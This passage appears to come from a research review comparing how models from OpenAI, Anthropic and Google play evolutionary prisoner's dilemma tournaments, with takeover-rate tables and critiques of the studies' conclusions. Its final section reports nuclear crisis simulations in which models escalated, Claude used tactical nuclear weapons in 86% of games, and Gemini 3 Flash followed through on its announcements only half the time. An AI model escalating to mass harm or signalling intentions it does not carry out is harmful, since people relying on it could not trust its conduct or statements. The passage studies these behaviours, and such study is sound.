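The models' written reasoning follows the same pattern. Affonso compared the words used in 41,520 rationales and found that models from different developers were 1.33 times as far apart as models from the same developer. When Anthropic's models were excluded, the ratio fell to 1.0, so models from the same developer were no more alike in wording than models from different developers. The Claude models have a recognisable style in this study, but they are also closely related, all from releases 4.5 and 4.6. OpenAI's eight models range from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5.4, so they had much more time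 to diverge.

### Strategies written before play

Before any matches in the evolutionary study by Willis and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompts. The "default" prompt described the game directly, "refine" had the model criticise and rewrite its first strategy, and "prose" disguised the game as a scenario such as a trade negotiation. ChatGPT-4o then turned every strategy into a Python program.

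The evolutionary part used a population of 12 players, each with a fixed attitude. Before each 1,000-round match, each player drew at random one of the 25 strategies for its attitude. After all the players had played each other, the program picked one to copy, favouring high scorers, and the copy replaced a player picked at random. This cycle, called a Moran process, repeated until all 12 players had the same attitude. If scores had no effect, an attitude that started with four of the 12 players would take over in a third of the runs.

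In 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar extended the experiment to four newer models. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over when play had no random errors. Populations in the first three columns started with four players of each attitude, and those in the last started with eight aggressive players, who would take over 67% of the time if scores had no effect.

| Model | Default | Prose | Refine | Default, aggressive majority |
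|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 13% | 19% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 12% | 4% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 14% | 16% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 5% | 23% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 21% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 19% | 27% | 36% |

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that Claude's disposition is stable across generations, because the aggressive attitude took over in 4% of runs with the older model and 2% with the newer one. That comparison uses only the default prompt and a balanced starting population. When aggressive players started in the majority, their success rate fell from 36% with the older model to 12% with the newer one, a change too large to be chance in the evolutionary runs.

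Willis and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o to program all the strategies, while in the extension each model programmed its own. A change from the older models to the newer ones could therefore also reflect better or worse programming.

Zúñiga Bolívar also regards the results as independent support for the 2025 styles, aggressive for Gemini and cooperative for OpenAI. But the takeover rates measure how well a model's aggressive strategies score, and an aggressive strategy can score well by cooperating. Under the default prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated 63% of the time with cooperative ones, and they took over more often than those of the other new models. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies cooperated less than 3% of the time, scored barely more than 1 point a round, and rarely took over. OpenAI's model therefore looked cooperative partly because its aggressive strategies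 defected too much to succeed.

The neutral strategies are closer to a model's own style, because the model isn't instructed to be friendly or hostile. When neutral strategies played each other under the default prompt, those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and both Gemini models cooperated at least 99.9% of the time, while those from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated 88.3% of the time.

The extension's most striking result, a 77% rate of aggressive takeover for Gemini 2.5 Flash, comes from the most hostile condition, in which eight of the 12 players were aggressive from the start and each move had a 10% chance of being reversed by accident. The other models' rates with the same prompt in that condition were between 64% and 70%, so Gemini's was only 7 to 13 percentage points higher.

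Zúñiga Bolívar calls a model's developer the strongest correlate of the outcomes but warns against treating it as their cause. For example, with the default prompt and a balanced start, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same 2% rate as the models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and only Google's other model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed.

The accidental reversals also test forgiveness, since players have to overlook some defections to keep cooperating. Under the default prompt, two cooperative strategies by Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 2.99 points a round without accidents and 2.07 with them, while ChatGPT-4o's fell from 3.00 to 2.62. So Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote less forgiving strategies than ChatGPT-4o, only months before Payne and Alloui-Cros described Claude 3 Haiku as the most forgiving player. With the prose prompt, the average for Claude's strategies fell only from 2.64 to 2.51. Claude Sonnet 4.6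 seemed to cope better with accidents than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Zúñiga Bolívar found that the improvement could be due to chance.

Other evolutionary studies don't give a consistent ranking either. Zúñiga Bolívar cites an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which players decide whether to donate to others based on the recipients' reputations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) found, by Zúñiga Bolívar's account, that newer models led to worse results for the population. That study used much larger populations and a different form of selection, either of which could explain the contrast with the generally cooperative outcomes in populations of 12.

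A brief search of preprints in October 2026 found no tournament between the three companies' models that included any model released since mid-2026. The closest match, *Not a Monolith* (2026), is about differences in cooperation between models from Chinese developers.

### From the prisoner's dilemma to nuclear crises

A style might also carry over to other kinds of conflict. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four it played against other models, while Claude won all six of its games. In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 escalated sharply and won six of eight, while Claude won only two of six. Payne sees "striking parallels" with the 2025 personalities. GPT-5.2's losing restraint resembles GPT-4o-mini's losing cooperation, but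 GPT-5.2 escalated when it faced a deadline, whereas GPT-4o-mini kept cooperating even when matches were likely to end after one round. Claude, the forgiving player of 2025, used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games. Gemini 3 Flash, which Payne calls "The Madman", did what it had announced only half the time, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash had retaliated consistently. The effect of deadlines is uncertain because they belonged to particular scenarios, and GPT-5.2 may have been reacting to other features of those scenarios. It also played only four games against other models without a deadline.
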